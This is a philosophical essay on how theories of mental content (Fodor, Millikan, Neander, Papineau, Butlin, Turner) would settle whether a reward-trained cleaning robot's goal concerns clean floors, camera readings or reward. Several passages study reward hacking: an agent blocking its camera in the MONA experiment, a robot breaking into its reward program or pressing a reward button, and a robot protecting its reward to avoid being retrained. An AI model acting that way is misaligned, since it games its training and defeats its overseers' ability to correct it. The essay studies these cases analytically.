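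This rules out the rival content but doesn't establish that the symbol means dog. According to the Stanford entry, the dog's power to cause the symbol no longer depends on any one pattern, but no pattern's power depends on the dog's either. If dogs changed so much that they stopped producing all of the familiar patterns, each pattern would still cause the symbol. So neither law is fundamental, and by Fodor's conditions the symbol has no meaning. Other theories in this family have the same difficulty. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that recent informational theories still pick the wrong link in the causal chain as a representation's content.

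The robot that uses a camera by day and a dust sensor by night is a small version of this case. If the camera is disconnected, clean floors can still activate G at night, so their power to do so doesn't depend on the camera reading. A critic can still propose the condition "the camera or the dust sensor reads 'clean'". If that condition lost its effect on G, clean floors would too, whereas tiles that fooled both sensors would not change the condition's effect on G. Fodor would have to deny that such a disjunction can figure in a law. That denial is easier to accept for people, who can tell that a dog is around from a bark, a lead in the hall, a neighbor's complaint and other signs with no obvious end, than for the robot, which has only two signs that an engineer could write down.

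His answer fails completely when every route from the floor to G passes through one point. Suppose the company feeds the reward to the network as an input, and G responds only to that number. The company could then add ten more sensors without giving the floor another route to G, because they would all affect G only through the reward. A single camera with one output creates the same bottleneck. In the original robot, reward was a bottleneck only during training, because whatever came to activate G did so through the updates that reward produced.

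### Dependence now and dependence in the past

A clean floor activates G today only because "clean" readings once brought reward. If that kind of dependence determined content, reward would look like the more fundamental cause, and one might conclude that G is about reward.

Fodor considered a parallel case in 1987. Food makes a dog salivate, and after Pavlov's training a bell does too. The bell causes salivation only because food did first, but salivation doesn't mean "food". Similarly, if a learner comes to apply a symbol to dogs entirely by observing foxes, the symbol shouldn't mean "fox" merely because foxes came first. To exclude such cases, Fodor counts only synchronic dependence. The dissertation *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990) contrasts this with Dretske's historical account and argues that neither theory achieves what its author hoped.

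History plays one small part in the 1990 version, which requires that Xs have actually caused some "X"s, however that link arose. If the company copied the trained weights into a second robot that had never received a reward, the copy's G would depend on floors and readings exactly as the original's does. Once a few clean floors had activated the copy's G, the theory would have to treat both Gs alike.

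On Fodor's theory, then, G isn't about reward in a frozen network that never sees reward, as the last row of the table of changes shows. Reward also fails the first condition. Even a robot that was still learning wouldn't show the dependence Fodor requires. If clean floors stopped bringing reward, they might eventually stop activating G, but only after many updates to the weights, and Fodor requires the link to fail at once. Someone who thinks that G is about reward because reward shaped it needs a theory in which a state's history determines its content.

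### A test of what the robot wants for its own sake

One want can depend on another in a similar way. A person may want to go to work only for the wages, and stop going when the wages stop. To test for this kind of dependence in a robot, the company would need a version that observes its reward, so that its predictions cover rewards as well as floors. The company could then give the robot evidence that one link has broken and see which plan it chooses. The robot's weights have to stay frozen during the test, or a change in behavior might come from new training rather than from what the robot has found out.

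In one trial, the robot learns that cleaning no longer brings reward but sorting boxes does. In another, it learns that pressing a button brings the same reward as cleaning the floor for less effort, and that it has time to do only one. The table gives the simplest reading of each combination of choices.

| | Ignores the button and cleans | Presses the button and leaves the floor dirty |
|---|---|---|
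| Keeps cleaning when it brings no reward | Wants a clean floor for its own sake, with no sign of wanting reward for its own sake | Wants both for their own sake, and its choice between them varies with effort |
| Stops cleaning when it brings no reward | Wants reward that it has earned by cleaning, or has something against the button | Wants a clean floor only as a means to reward |

The trials work best together. A robot that sorts boxes might still care somewhat about the floor, but more about reward. If it also presses the button, that strengthens the evidence that reward is its main aim, though only a trial in which its actions no longer affected its reward would show whether it cared about the floor at all. A robot that keeps cleaning without reward might be following a habit that its predictions don't influence, so the company should check that it changes its plans when it learns,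 for instance, that its mop spreads dirt. Pressing the button is also ambiguous if the robot can clean afterwards. It might be protecting its reward so that nobody can train it to stop cleaning, as Pope expects a system with other goals to do.

All of this requires the robot to know about the break. If the company switches off reward for the original cleaning robot, which has never observed reward, the robot will keep cleaning whether its goal concerns the floor, the reading or the reward, so its persistence isn't evidence that it cares about floors. Similarly, a robot's failure to press a button it doesn't know about isn't evidence about its goals.

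Even with an informed robot, the trials show only which aim serves which, not what G refers to. Cleaning still produces "clean" readings when there is no reward, so a robot that keeps cleaning might want the readings. The company could repeat the trials with a photograph in place of the button, and researchers have tried a related test of intention on agents trained to play the video game CoinRun. But describing the robot as having learned that the photograph produces a reading without a clean floor already assumes that some of its states are about floors and others about readings.

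Being instrumental also doesn't change what a want is about. Someone who walks to the station only to catch a train will turn back on hearing that no trains are running, but until then they wanted to get to the station. Similarly, a robot that cleans only for the reward could still have an evaluator that represents clean floors.

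## What the concepts inside a goal refer to, by their selected function

A damaged heart that can no longer pump blood still has the function of pumping it. Teleosemantics derives the content of inner states from functions of this kind, which usually depend on history. Fodor's theory leaves out most of a state's history, so teleosemantics is the more natural choice for anyone who thinks training determines what the robot's goal is about.

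The robot's goal contains a concept of a clean floor. The robot also uses that concept descriptively, when G becomes active in response to what the camera shows. This concept alone doesn't determine what would fulfil the goal, but the goal can't be about clean floors if the concept refers to something else.

### Functions and malfunctions

On the etiological theory, an organ's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier organs of its type. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only pumping is their function, because the sound didn't help earlier animals survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories gives the example of a pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin because of internal damage. Secreting melatonin is still its function, because earlier pineal glands were selected for doing so. Teleosemantics explains error in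 the same way. An inner state that has the function of indicating cats keeps that function even when it occurs with only a fox there, so it misrepresents the fox as a cat.

A trait can lose its function over time. A penguin's flippers descend from wings but no longer have the function of flight, so some philosophers count only recent selection. These functions also don't imply anything about what anyone ought to do. If G turned out to have the function of indicating camera readings, that would be a fact about its past, and the company could still regret it.

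The robot has no ancestors, but most teleosemanticists accept other kinds of selection besides the evolutionary kind. Dretske appeals to conditioning and David Papineau to learning, and the Stanford entry mentions a proposal to count any process that retains some things and not others, even if nothing gets copied. Training seems to qualify, since its updates strengthened the patterns of activity that led to reward and weakened others. (A robot that came together by chance, with exactly the same network, would have no such functions, which many philosophers find hard to accept.)

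### The function of indicating

Dretske's idea is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The bacteria are a problem for this idea because their magnets could have either of two functions. Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* makes the problem precise with a simplified theory modelled on Dretske's. In this theory, a state indicates a condition if the condition makes the state more likely than it would otherwise be, and this isn't a coincidence, so indication doesn't require certainty. Indicating the condition is the state's function if doing so benefited past creatures and helps to explain why the state exists today.

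Martínez gives the example of Democritus, a creature whose brain has a mechanism that switches on near anything orange and round and makes him eat it. Most orange, round things near him are peaches, which are good for him. When he bites into an orange ball, the mechanism has given a false alarm if it indicates peaches, but a correct detection if it indicates orange, round things. Democritus eats the same things either way, and Martínez shows that the mechanism contributes equally to fitness under both descriptions.

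The same calculation works for the robot if reward takes the place of fitness. Let each reward be 1. Since no reward followed when G was inactive, G's average contribution under a candidate content F is

P(F) · P(on | F) · w(on | F) + P(not F) · P(on | not F) · w(on | not F)

where "on" means that G is active and w is the average reward in the case described. For a clean floor this is 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.51. For a "clean" reading it is 0.51 × 1 × 1 + 0 = 0.51. Training history therefore gives G as much credit for indicating floors as for indicating readings.

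The two sums have different parts, though. An orange ball does Democritus no good, whereas the robot got as much reward for each episode with hidden dirt as for each clean floor. If G has the function of indicating clean floors, its 100 false alarms were rewarded as much as its hits. That seems odd for a function, and it raises the question of what the success depended on.

### Millikan's producers and consumers

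Some monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators. They run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm, and look down when they hear a snake alarm. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, holds that these responses determine what the calls represent, so the eagle alarm is true when looking up would help the monkeys survive.

Papineau uses the terms "produce" and "consume", which Millikan made familiar. One monkey produces the signal and others consume it, meaning that they act on it. Millikan finds the same arrangement inside a single animal. When a frog shoots its tongue at a small, dark, moving thing, its visual system produces a signal and the motor system that controls the tongue consumes it.

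Millikan begins with the function of the consumer of the frog's signal, which is to supply food. She then looks at the past occasions when the consumer did this in the way that led natural selection to favour it. The signal's content is whatever in the world it had to correspond to on those occasions for the consumer to succeed. Catching a pellet does the frog no good, so the signal means that there is frog food at a certain place and time. The signal can be unreliable, as long as it matched food often enough for frogs to benefit, so Millikan needs neither a probability of 1 nor Dretske's channel conditions.

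This seems to solve the distance problem for frogs, because neither light nor a retinal image can feed a frog. One objection is that without the light there would have been no signal and so no meal. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, replies on Millikan's behalf that one should hold the signal fixed and ask what else explains the consumer's success. Light matters only because it causes the signal. If the signal occurred without the light, the tongue would still catch a fly that was there.

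Success also depended on oxygen and gravity, but these are present whether or not the signal occurs, so a defender can exclude them by counting only conditions specific to the signal. Other conditions are harder to exclude. A frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from any fly if a crow is standing nearby. Karen Neander argued that Millikan's theory makes the signal mean something like "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan answers that the signal could mean this only if the frog's visual system were sensitive to something that carried information about infections and crows, and it isn't. Martínez has criticized this answer, and Artiga thinks the theory determines which object the signal is about but not which of the object's properties. For example, it helped both that the fly was nutritious and that it was small enough to swallow.

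### What consumes the robot's concept

Suppose that when G becomes active, a control routine stops the mopping and sends the robot back to its dock. That routine consumes G's signal. The planner also consumes G's scores, and the argument for it would be much the same. Suppose also, though this is open to dispute, that training kept the routine because it brought reward and not because it left floors clean. Artiga's test then gives these results.

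| Signal held fixed | Far condition without the near one | Near condition without the far one |
|---|---|---|
| Frog's prey signal | There is a fly but no light from it, and the frog eats | There is the usual light but no fly, and the frog goes hungry |
| Robot's G | The floor is clean but the camera doesn't read "clean", and no reward follows | The camera reads "clean" but the floor is dirty, and reward follows |

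The robot's results are the reverse of the frog's. Light on the retina contributes to a meal only by causing the signal. The camera reading causes G's activity, but it also causes the reward directly, so it still explains the routine's success when G's activity is held fixed. In the episodes with hidden dirt, the robot was rewarded for a "clean" reading even though the floor was not clean. In training, the floor was never clean with G active but no "clean" reading, but the company knows how it assigned reward and can say what would have happened. On Millikan's theory, then, the robot's concept appears to refer to the reading, and G made no errors in training.

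Someone who thinks the concept refers to the floor could point out that Millikan requires the explanation to cover most past successes, not all of them. In 5,000 of the 5,100 rewarded episodes, the camera read "clean" because the floor was clean. But Millikan also asks for the least detailed explanation of this kind, the one that mentions only what was especially relevant. Explaining the successes by the floor also requires mentioning the reading, since the floor affected reward through it. The reading explains them without any mention of the floor, and it covers the other 100 episodes too.

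Removing those 100 episodes wouldn't change this, because reward would still have depended on the reading. The result would change if the company trained the robot in a simulation and computed reward directly from the state of the simulated floor. A "clean" reading over hidden dirt would then earn no reward, and the robot's case would match the frog's. On Millikan's theory, the concept would be about the floor, although a critic could ask whether it was about floors or only simulated ones.

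### The kimu

Millikan's theory can assign a content that seems to have nothing to do with what a creature notices. The Stanford entry retells a story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski about color-blind animals called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill, where they can see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the kimu that climb the hill survive.

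Pietroski thinks B obviously means that something is red. On Millikan's theory, it means that there are no snorf here, because the absence of snorf explained the kimu's success. Yet the kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would go and join them.

Millikan accepts the result and distinguishes the property that a state represents from the property that causes it. Otherwise, a tortoise could not think of something as food, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red, so Millikan's interpretation makes better sense of the behavior. This reply isn't very convincing, because wanting to see something red is reason enough to climb a hill. Cognitive scientists also assign contents to explain how an animal's perception works,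 whether or not those contents make its behavior look sensible. Neander and Schulte therefore object that, in standard theories of vision, an animal represents surface features before anything deeper, while Millikan's theory sometimes skips the surface features.

The robot trained in simulation could behave like the kimu. If someone taped a photograph of a clean floor over its lens, it might stop mopping and return to its dock. Millikan would say that it had misrepresented the floor, while Pietroski could say that it had correctly detected the only thing it could ever detect. So even basing reward on the floor itself would give the robot a concept about floors only if Millikan is right about the kimu.

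### Neander's response functions

Neander bases content on how the producer of a state responds, not on what its consumer needs. A perceptual system has the function of responding to a property if that property caused earlier systems to produce a certain state and this helps explain why selection favoured those systems. On Neander's test, as Balthazar sets it out, a property is the cause if the state would still have occurred had the object kept that property and lost a rival one, but would not have occurred had the object kept only the rival. In toads, shape and motion pass this test, because a piece of cardboard that moves like a worm activates their prey-detecting cells, while food that lacks the right shape and motion doesn't.

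On this theory, the frog's signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. It can't mean that food is there, because the frog's visual system can't respond to nutritional value and so can't have been selected for responding to it. For the same reason, the kimu's state B means that something is red. The frog's signal is therefore correct when the frog snaps at a pellet, which some philosophers find hard to accept. The theory still allows for errors, such as when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

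Because the theory is input-oriented, it faces the distance problem. A frog's visual system responds to a fly by responding to the light that comes from it, and Neander grants that the system was selected for doing both. She therefore adds that a state represents the farther cause rather than the nearer one if selection favoured responding to the nearer cause because that was a means of responding to the farther one, and not the other way round.

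The Stanford entry reports that Price, in *Teleosemantics re-examined* (2014), and Artiga have questioned whether the clause is consistent with the theory's basic idea. The doubt is understandable, because if a state represents whatever its producer has the function of responding to, and that includes light, the clause has to exclude a content that the basic idea implies. The reasoning behind the clause also seems to go further than Neander would like, because a toad arguably responds to things with a worm's shape and motion as a means of responding to worms. Neander can reply that a thing's being a worm doesn't itself cause the toad's cells to fire.

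That reply doesn't always work. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, defends the clause against the charge of inconsistency but argues that the distance problem remains. Garson describes Schulte's example of an insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Toads need potassium and have evolved to catch these insects only when they are red. The potassium causes the toad's response by way of the color, and responding to the color is useful as a way of responding to the potassium. Neander's clause would therefore make the toad's state represent potassium, a hidden property, even though Neander wants perceptual states to represent surface properties. Schulte would choose the more immediate cause, the color. Garson finds this plausible but thinks the example concerns which property the toad attributes to the insect, not the distance problem.

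Neander's test of causation rules out part of what the company wants the robot's concept to mean. A floor with hidden dirt activates G, while clean tiles that look dirty don't, so G responds to how the visible floor looks, not to whether the whole floor is clean. Even if the robot's concept were about the floor, it would probably mean something like "no dirt in view", and activating G in the 100 episodes with hidden dirt would not be an error.

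We then have to use the clause to choose between the look of the floor and the camera reading. The robot responds to the floor by responding to the reading, just as a frog responds to a fly by responding to light. But the clause also concerns why selection favoured the nearer response. Responding to light benefited frogs because it was a way of responding to prey. In the robot's training, reward depended on the reading itself, so training would have favoured responding to readings whatever had produced them. The floor therefore fails the clause. The reading satisfies it when compared with anything nearer to G, since responding to activity in the network's early layers brought reward only as a means of responding to the reading.

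Garson's restatement of the clause gives a different answer. Of two candidates, it picks the one that the other carries information about. Neander understands information causally, so the reading carries information about the floor, but not vice versa. The concept would therefore be about the floor no matter how the company had assigned reward. The theory is supposed to rest on selection, so the original wording is probably the better guide.

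### What a symbol was optimized to reflect

Abram Demski's *Teleosemantics!* (2023) proposes a simpler version for readers who work on AI alignment, in which a symbol means whatever it "has been optimized to accurately reflect". On this view, a map is about a territory, and the territory isn't about the map, because someone adjusted the map to fit the territory. Mutual information can't explain this difference because it is the same in both directions. Similarly, the training algorithm adjusted the network so that G matched the "clean" readings, rather than adjusting the readings to match G.

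One difficulty is that training optimized the robot for reward and never scored G for accuracy. Demski discusses a similar worry that if people chose their words purely for the consequences, they would never choose them for accuracy, and by this definition their words would mean nothing. Demski doubts this, because speakers can pursue accuracy as a step towards other goals. Training may similarly have required the robot's evaluator to be accurate, but only about the readings, since an evaluator that tracked them badly would favour plans that brought no reward.

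The strongest objection in the comments on the post is that the definition may explain one mind by appeal to another. To find out what someone optimized a symbol to reflect, we may have to know what that person was thinking of, and then explain how those thoughts got their content. Another commenter answers that some optimization doesn't involve a mind. Natural selection doesn't, and neither does the algorithm that updated the robot's weights. In a later post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski traces a language model's purposes from the training algorithm to the people who designed it and from them to evolution, but doesn't think a theory of meaning has to require such an origin.

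The answer to the objection creates a problem in the robot's case. If the algorithm did the optimizing, no further mind needs explaining, but the robot's concept is about readings, because the algorithm had access only to rewards that depended on readings. If the company did the optimizing, the concept could be about floors, because the company's engineers were trying to make the network track clean floors. But then the concept gets its content from the engineers' thoughts, and the commenter's question arises again for those thoughts.

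## Whether training selects a goal for its outcomes or for its reward

A desire, unlike a percept, can help to bring about what it represents. If Nora's desire for tea has the right effects, she drinks some. On a theory that derives content from selection, a desire's content therefore depends on which results of earlier desires of the same kind explain why the desire persists. The cleaning robot's mopping led to clean floors, "clean" readings and reward, and each helps to explain why training kept the evaluator G, so this test doesn't single out one of them as what G represents.

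### Desires as states with an effect to produce

Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, holds that a desire is satisfied by the effect it has the biological purpose of producing. A desire has that purpose if past selection favoured it, or the ability to form desires of its type, because it produced that effect. Learning counts as selection, as when a pigeon comes to press a bar because pressing it has brought food. Papineau imagines a woman who keeps wanting to visit a spot in a park and isn't sure why. It might be the flowers or the restful atmosphere. Everyday psychology may have no answer, but on his theory she wants whichever effect of her earlier visits led the desire to survive.

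Papineau starts with desires because functions are always effects, and a belief has no particular effect of its own. Someone who believes there is ice cream in the fridge will open the fridge if they want ice cream, but may keep out of the kitchen if they are trying to lose weight. On his account, a belief's truth condition is the condition under which the actions it prompts would fulfil the desires it works with. How many of the robot's beliefs were true therefore depends on what its goal was. Suppose that in the 100 episodes with hidden dirt, the robot's model predicted that mopping the visible floor would achieve the goal. All 100 predictions were false if the goal was a clean floor, but true if it was reward.

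Millikan's account of directive representations is similar, but it bases their content on the function of the consumer, the system that uses the representation. A directive representation is about what its consumer has the function of bringing about under its guidance. A honeybee's waggle dance represents nectar as lying in a certain place and also directs other bees to fly there. One rule links all dances to their destinations, so a dance for a field that no earlier dance was about still has a definite content. In the robot, the planner consumes G's scores. To determine the planner's function, Millikan would also have to say which results of its past plans explain why training kept the planner.

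Schulte (2019) writes in *Naturalizing the content of desire* that most naturalists assume some version of this approach to desire will turn out to be correct, but he considers the standard version deeply problematic.

### Desires that can't bring about their objects

Some desires can't have been selected for their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Nobody has wanted this before, so the desire has no past results for which it could have been selected. People also desire suicide, though it has never improved anyone's fitness or brought them a reward. Others want sunny weather or want to change the past, and these desires can't contribute to their own fulfilment.

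Papineau could reply that desires have parts. Once some basic desires and beliefs have content, so do the concepts in them, and people can recombine those concepts in new ways. John, for example, has wanted to bury things before and has had beliefs about phones and trees. Papineau argues the same way about beliefs that could never help anyone act, such as the belief that all one's actions will fail. The Stanford entry says the reply would need more detail to be convincing, but the general idea seems right for people, who have plenty of ordinary desires to build the strange ones from.

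Composition helps less with the robot. It could give the robot the goal of keeping a floor clean for a year, but only by building on a simpler goal, and selection would already have fixed what that goal was about. If the simpler goal was about reward rather than clean floors, the new goal would be about a year of reward.

### Every link explains why training kept G

When G gave a high score to a plan that worked, the results followed in this order:

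plan → mopping → clean floor (D) → "clean" reading (S) → reward (R) → G's weights kept

If the mop had only smeared the dirt around, the camera had been broken, or the company had forgotten to connect the reward program, training would not have kept G in its present form. The links aren't quite equal, because in the episodes with hidden dirt the chain went through S and R without going through D. But a thing can have a function it doesn't always perform. As Papineau points out in *Teleosemantics*, the function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, though nearly all sperm fail to do so.

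The same abundance of effects occurs in animals. Papineau, in *Is Representation Rife?*, calls it a "concertina" of functions. The desire for sex has the function of producing sexual activity, conception and healthy offspring, because natural selection would not have favoured it without the later effects. Yet people often want sex without wanting to conceive or have children. A theory that says the content of a desire is the effect it has the function of producing must therefore explain which of these effects is the content.

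### From perception to motivation

Neander's clause selects among the causes of a state according to which response was a means to which. A frog responds to light as a means of responding to a small moving thing, so its visual state is about the small moving thing and not the light. A parallel argument seems to apply to goals. Training favoured cleaning floors because clean floors were a means to reward, not the reverse. If a goal is about the effect that the other effects served, then the robot's goal is about reward.

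The clause always favours whatever lies farther along the chain from the inner state. In perception, the chain runs from the floor to the reading to G, so the clause can favour the floor, which is part of the world, over the reading. For goals, the chain runs from G to the floor to the reward, so the same clause would make goals about the reward, which is a signal, even though it was meant to stop percepts from being about signals.

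The premise about training is hard to deny. If clean floors had stopped bringing reward early on, the robot would have learned to do something else. If the company had rewarded it for sorting boxes, training would have favoured sorting boxes whatever happened to the floors. Neander offers the clause only as part of a theory of perception, so accepting it there doesn't commit anyone to the argument about goals. But someone who accepts the clause because it identifies what selection was for should have a reason for dropping it for goals.

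One reason is that the same argument would make G's goal its own survival, since reward was itself a means to the update that kept G's weights. It would also make hunger a desire for offspring, since eating is a means to nutrition and nutrition is a means to reproduction. But someone who eats a good dinner and never has children still got what they were hungry for.

A defender could answer that keeping the weights is selection itself, rather than another effect that selection favoured. That is reasonable, but it raises the question of whether reward is also part of the selection process. Either way, the argument from means and ends needs a stopping point and doesn't provide one.

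### The specific function of a goal

Papineau follows an earlier paper by Neander in stopping the chain of effects at a part's specific function, which is the most immediate effect the part should produce, at the level of analysis where it appears as a single component. The lungs have the functions of oxygenating the blood and getting oxygen to the muscles, but only the first is their specific function. If they don't oxygenate the blood, they are probably malfunctioning, whereas if oxygen doesn't reach the muscles, the lungs may be working perfectly and the fault may lie with the heart. Thirst has the specific function of getting water into the body, and it has done this even if a faulty stomach then prevents the water from doing any good.

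The same test works on the robot's chain:

| Missing effect | Where the fault probably lies | Does it suggest a fault in G? |
|---|---|---|
| Floor with no dirt in view | G, the robot's model or its motors | Perhaps |
| "Clean" reading from such a floor | Camera | No |
| Reward after the reading | Company's reward program | No |
| Weights kept after the reward | Training algorithm | No |

By this test, the robot's goal seems to be about the world rather than its reward. Reward was one of the effects that explained G's survival, but other equipment had to produce that reward, just as the heart has to move the blood that the lungs have oxygenated. The goal isn't everything the company wanted, though. The robot lost no reward for leaving hidden dirt, so the most immediate effect that mattered was arguably a floor with no visible dirt.

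The first row has a "perhaps" because the floor can stay dirty without any fault in G. The mop may be broken, or the model may have wrongly predicted that water would remove grease. Similarly, a person can go without sex because they have no partner, or without ice cream because they believed a closed shop was open. Applied strictly, the test seems to make the content of a desire the attempt rather than the result. On an engineer's diagram with separate boxes for the evaluator, the model, the planner and the motors, the evaluator's most immediate effect is to produce a number, and that is not plausibly the robot's goal. Papineau needs a coarser diagram and a reason for choosing it that doesn't depend on already knowing what the goal is.

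Papineau accepts a related point about simple animals. A frog uses one channel of visual information to catch flies and others to avoid obstacles and threats. Its prey signal belongs to a system that catches prey, which is part of larger systems that also swallow and digest the prey. Papineau suggests that the signal may mean "fly" relative to the first system, "stomach-filler" relative to the next, and "nutrient source" relative to the largest. He thinks beliefs and desires can avoid this relativity, but only if we treat them as parts of a belief-desire system and not of a larger one. Otherwise, a person's beliefs about possible sexual partners would count as beliefs about possible co-parents.

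It is unclear whether the robot qualifies. Papineau's standards are fairly low. Some drives combined with sensory states would be enough, without consciousness or anything like sentences in the head. But he also expects belief-like states to serve a range of desires, and the robot's model serves only one evaluator. If the robot is more like the frog, what its goal is about depends on what we count as part of the system. The goal is about the floor if we count only the robot, but it could be about reward if we count the whole training setup, including the camera, the reward program and the learning algorithm. After training, the company removes the reward program and the algorithm, leaving only the smaller system.

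### Fitness and what animals want

A more direct reply to the argument for reward draws on evolution. Natural selection favours whatever leads to reproduction, but animals needn't want to reproduce. Papineau imagines "super-rational" creatures whose only aim is to pass on their genes, and who choose every action by working out how best to do so. People, by contrast, go on eating chocolate even after learning that it makes them fat and doesn't help them pass on their genes.

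He also describes a soldier, Cuthbert Coward, who would rather stay unharmed than win the battle. If fighting would improve Cuthbert's reproductive prospects, natural selection might dispose him to believe, falsely, that he won't be hurt. His desire to stay unharmed would then not keep him from fighting. If he really desired reproductive success, he would not need the false belief in order to fight.

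These cases show that a process can select by one standard and produce creatures that want something else, but not that it always will. Papineau explains that evolution gave our ancestors aims such as food, warmth and sex because they couldn't work out what would maximize reproduction, whereas these nearer aims were manageable and correlated reasonably well with it. Reward in training is often much easier to work out, since it may arrive a moment after the outcome. An agent that observes reward could learn what causes it more easily than our ancestors could have learned what leads to grandchildren.

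The comparison with evolution fits the cleaning robot better because the robot never observes its reward. The robot probably has no separate concept of reward, but this doesn't refute the view that its goal is about reward because of what G was for.

### Reward as the selector

A sieve with one-centimetre holes keeps stones because they are more than a centimetre wide, not because they stay in the sieve. Perhaps reward is like staying in the sieve. It would then explain how training selected the goal G, but training would not have selected G for producing reward.

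Butlin's account of selection and learning supports this. Both processes need something with features that can persist or change, an environment that provides its inputs and is affected by its outputs, and feedback that determines which features persist. In evolution the feedback is the number of offspring, and in reinforcement learning it includes reward. A feature's function is to produce the effect that made it persist, which that effect did by helping to bring about the right feedback. On this account, the function of G is to produce the effect, not the feedback.

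However, a stone can stay in the sieve only by being wide, whereas an agent can sometimes get reward in more than one way. In the *MONA* experiment, the agent got reward for blocking its own camera. Imagine a robot that cleaned the floor in some training episodes and broke into the reward program in others. If training kept an evaluator that favoured both plans, reward might be the only relevant thing the plans' successes had in common. It would then be harder to deny that the evaluator survived because it produced reward.

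Nothing like this happened to the cleaning robot. But if we take reward out of the chain, the last effect is the reading, and the reward program responded to readings, not floors. The same difficulty arises with the Stanford entry's account of Papineau's theory, on which learned desires have the function of bringing about conditions that constituted a reward. A pigeon's reward is food, and the robot's counterpart is whatever makes the program issue a positive number, which is a "clean" reading. To conclude that G is about the floor, one still needs something like Papineau's test of what G itself is responsible for.

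### Butlin on functions and goals

Butlin describes reward as the feedback, but he also gives it a central place in his account of goals. He begins with Dretske's theory of agency, on which a system's behaviour is an action if the system has inner states that correlate with some feature of its environment, learns to produce the behaviour when it is in those states, and learns this partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets these conditions. So does AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity in it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training strengthens the link between that pattern and the label "panda" because of the correlation. Butlin thinks AlexNet is not an agent, so Dretske's conditions must leave something out.

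AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the training program supplied the correct label after each picture. Its outputs did not affect which pictures it received later. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct action, and a system's actions affect its later inputs. The system must learn to use those effects to do well over a whole episode. Butlin holds that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively as a result of learning that was sensitive to instrumental value. This learning must use information about how outputs lead from one input to another, and must have the function of promoting a certain kind of feedback over whole episodes.

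The learning can meet this condition without a model of the world. The R-Max algorithm builds tables of what each action leads to and searches ahead through them, while Monte Carlo control records how much reward followed each action in each state and prefers the actions with the higher averages. Both can train agents. A program that learns from reward which of several slot machines pays best usually isn't an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A program that only computes the best route through a complete model it was given isn't one either, because it hasn't learned. Butlin also excludes a network that learns to copy an agent's moves by supervised learning. A trained robot with frozen weights still counts, because its outputs result from the right kind of learning.

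This account separates the functions of a system's parts from the goals of the whole system. Training gives functions to AlexNet's internal features, which persist because they helped to produce correct labels. But each of AlexNet's answers is judged only against the label for that picture, so we don't need to know what happened several pictures later to explain why it answered "panda". Fetching a mop, however, brings the robot no reward by itself, and there may be no correct action except in relation to what comes afterwards. The robot fetches the mop because doing so contributed to greater cumulative reward over the episode. Explanations of this kind apply to systems that interact with their environment over time, and Butlin thinks they are what justify saying that such a system has a goal.

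Fetching the mop contributed to clean floors as well as to reward, but Butlin would presumably say that the explanation should mention reward because the learning algorithm followed it. With the same algorithm and a different reward, the robot would have learned different behaviour, and cleanliness would have explained none of it. So G could have the function of producing clean floors while cumulative reward sets the standard for what the robot as a whole does. Butlin adds that the account isn't meant to describe having a goal in mind, or the difference between goal-directed behaviour and habit.

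### Optimized for one thing, aiming at another

Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, distinguishes what a system has been optimized for from what the system is optimizing for. Engineers can optimize a bottle cap for sealing a bottle, but the cap isn't trying to achieve anything. Evolution optimized humans for replication, but humans mostly pursue other things, and Mikulik observes that donating eggs or sperm would be far more common if people cared about replication itself. A trained agent might pursue nothing, like the bottle cap, or it might pursue goals of its own, as humans do.

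Mikulik's main example is an agent that learns to reach the exit in a set of mazes where the exit door is always red. Engineers then freeze its policy and test it in mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. The agent might find the blue doors, twitch and walk into walls, or skilfully navigate to a red object in every maze. The training reward was the same in all three cases, so if it makes sense to say that the agent is aiming at doors in the first case and at red things in the third, the difference must lie in the policies.

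Mikulik also argues that reward can't be a policy's objective because the policy chooses each action without access to the reward signal, and "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". This seems too strong. People pursue fame after death and the welfare of distant strangers, neither of which they can observe directly. To do so, they need some way to represent these things, and an agent could learn to represent its reward by reading about how engineers train such agents. The argument works better as a reason to doubt that a simple policy represents reward than as proof that no policy could aim at it.

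*Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer by its behaviour, as an agent that gets lots of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Such an agent needn't represent reward explicitly. Turner renames reward a "cognition-updater" to weaken the suggestion that agents must like it. Suppose a robot has learned to put trash in a bin, and then discovers that pressing a button triggers updates to its own network. Pressing the button would make it more likely to press the button again. Turner sees no reason why the robot would want that if training has only reinforced thoughts about trash.

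One objection is that training selects agents for getting reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it, and that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If the exit is the only red object in a maze and reaching it always brings reward, training selects equally for reaching exits, reaching red things and getting reward. In the cleaning robot's training, "clean" readings always accompanied reward, but clean floors did so only approximately. A robot that also cleaned under the sofa would have earned no extra reward, and would have earned less if the company deducted reward for time spent. So Turner's reply allows for a goal other than reward, but it supports a goal about readings, or about visible dirt, more than one about the whole floor.

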